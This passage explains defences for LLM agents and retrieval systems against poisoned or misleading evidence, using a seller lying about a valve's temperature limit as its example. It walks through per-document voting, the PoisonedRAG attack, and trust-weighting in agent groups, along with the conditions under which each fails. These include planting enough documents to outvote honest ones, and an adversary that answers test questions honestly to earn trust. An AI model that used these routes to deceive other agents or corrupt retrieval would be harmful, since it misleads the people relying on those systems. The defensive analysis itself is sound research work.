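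The side arguing for the wrong answer can still mislead with a matching quotation, by quoting a character's lie or leaving out the next sentence, and the judge relies on the opponent to point this out. The method therefore needs a competent opponent with access to the same text, and a text that the adversary did not write. A purchasing agent could use it to settle what a genuine 60-page datasheet says about the K-20, but the program will also confirm every quotation from a forged one.

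### Answering from one document at a time

When a model reads ten documents together, one persuasive forgery can change how it interprets the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prevent this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. However persuasive a forgery is, it affects only the answer generated from that document.

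In the simplest version, each document gets one vote. Suppose a search for the K-20's limit returns ten documents, three of them planted. Of the seven honest ones, five give 150 °C, one gives 200 °C by mistake and one does not mention the limit. The system counts five votes for 150 °C and four for 200 °C, so it gives the right answer whatever the three forgeries contain. The general condition is

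honest votes for the right answer > honest votes for the wrong answer + planted documents

or, in this case, 5 > 1 + 3. This is what makes the method *certifiable*: within the assumed limit on planted documents, the guarantee covers every possible wording of them, including wordings that nobody has tried.

The guarantee holds only while the number of planted documents stays within the limit. If the adversary plants a fourth document that pushes one of the honest 150 °C pages out of the results, the vote becomes five to four for 200 °C. In the main *PoisonedRAG* attack, planted texts took most of the places in the results, so voting would have made the wrong answer more certain. The method therefore depends on the search to keep planted documents in the minority.

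Some questions also need more than one document. If one page states that the K-20 has a soft seal and another states that this seal fails above 150 °C, neither gives the answer alone. The voting rule that rejects a lone forgery also rejects a valid correction that appears in only one document. When a manufacturer lowers a valve's limit, the first accurate notice may be outvoted by nine outdated catalogue pages.

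### Giving unreliable agents less weight

One defence for a group of agents is to reduce the influence of members that are often wrong. Abedini and colleagues had a central manager mix questions with known answers into the agents' work and use each agent's results to adjust how much weight the others gave it. They report that the defence made attacks much less successful while the group continued to work well together. It also worked against adaptive adversaries when the agents' stubbornness was set suitably.

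The equations show where the method should fail. For example, a group might have five honest agents, with the same stubbornness (0.2) and resistance (0.5) as in the earlier valve example, and one adversary that never changes its position. If every agent hears every other and the adversary gets a fifth of the attention, its starting position makes up 40% of the group's average final belief. Cutting its weight to a twentieth lowers that share to 24%.

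If the adversary is the hub of a star network, its share is 72% regardless of the weight, because the other agents have no one else to trust. A factory with this kind of network needs to add a second line of communication before improving its trust score.

An adversarial seller could also answer the test questions honestly and lie only about the K-20, in which case its track record would be a poor guide. An honest but weak agent, meanwhile, loses influence even on the one question where it knows more than the others. These problems limit the defence but don't make it useless.

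### Matching defences to arguments

The next table shows how these defences apply to the four ways the seller can use evidence. Most entries are inferred from how each defence works, because few experiments have tested the four separately.

| Defence | Genuine documents, picked one-sidedly | Genuine datasheet for the wrong valve | Invented report cited in a message | Invented report planted on a website |
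|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about false citations | Little help | Little help | Helps | May help |
| Checking that the source exists | No help | No help | Catches it | Catches it only if the agent contacts the real laboratory |
| Checking that it says what the arguer claims | Catches misquotation only | No help | No document to check | No help |
| Checking that it answers the question | Catches documents that never state the limit | Catches it | No help | No help |
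| One vote per document | Fails if chosen documents dominate | Helps if most documents concern the K-20 | Limits it to one vote | Helps while forgeries are few |
| Balanced training | Weak on unfamiliar facts | Weak on unfamiliar facts | Weak on unfamiliar facts | Weak on unfamiliar facts |
| Weighting agents by trust | Helps if the seller has a bad record | Helps if the seller has a bad record | Helps if the seller has a bad record | No help if the agent finds the page itself |

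The first column is the weakest. Searching for the evidence the seller left out, starting with the manufacturer's datasheet for the K-20, would help there. None of the experiments above tested an agent instructed to look for missing documents.
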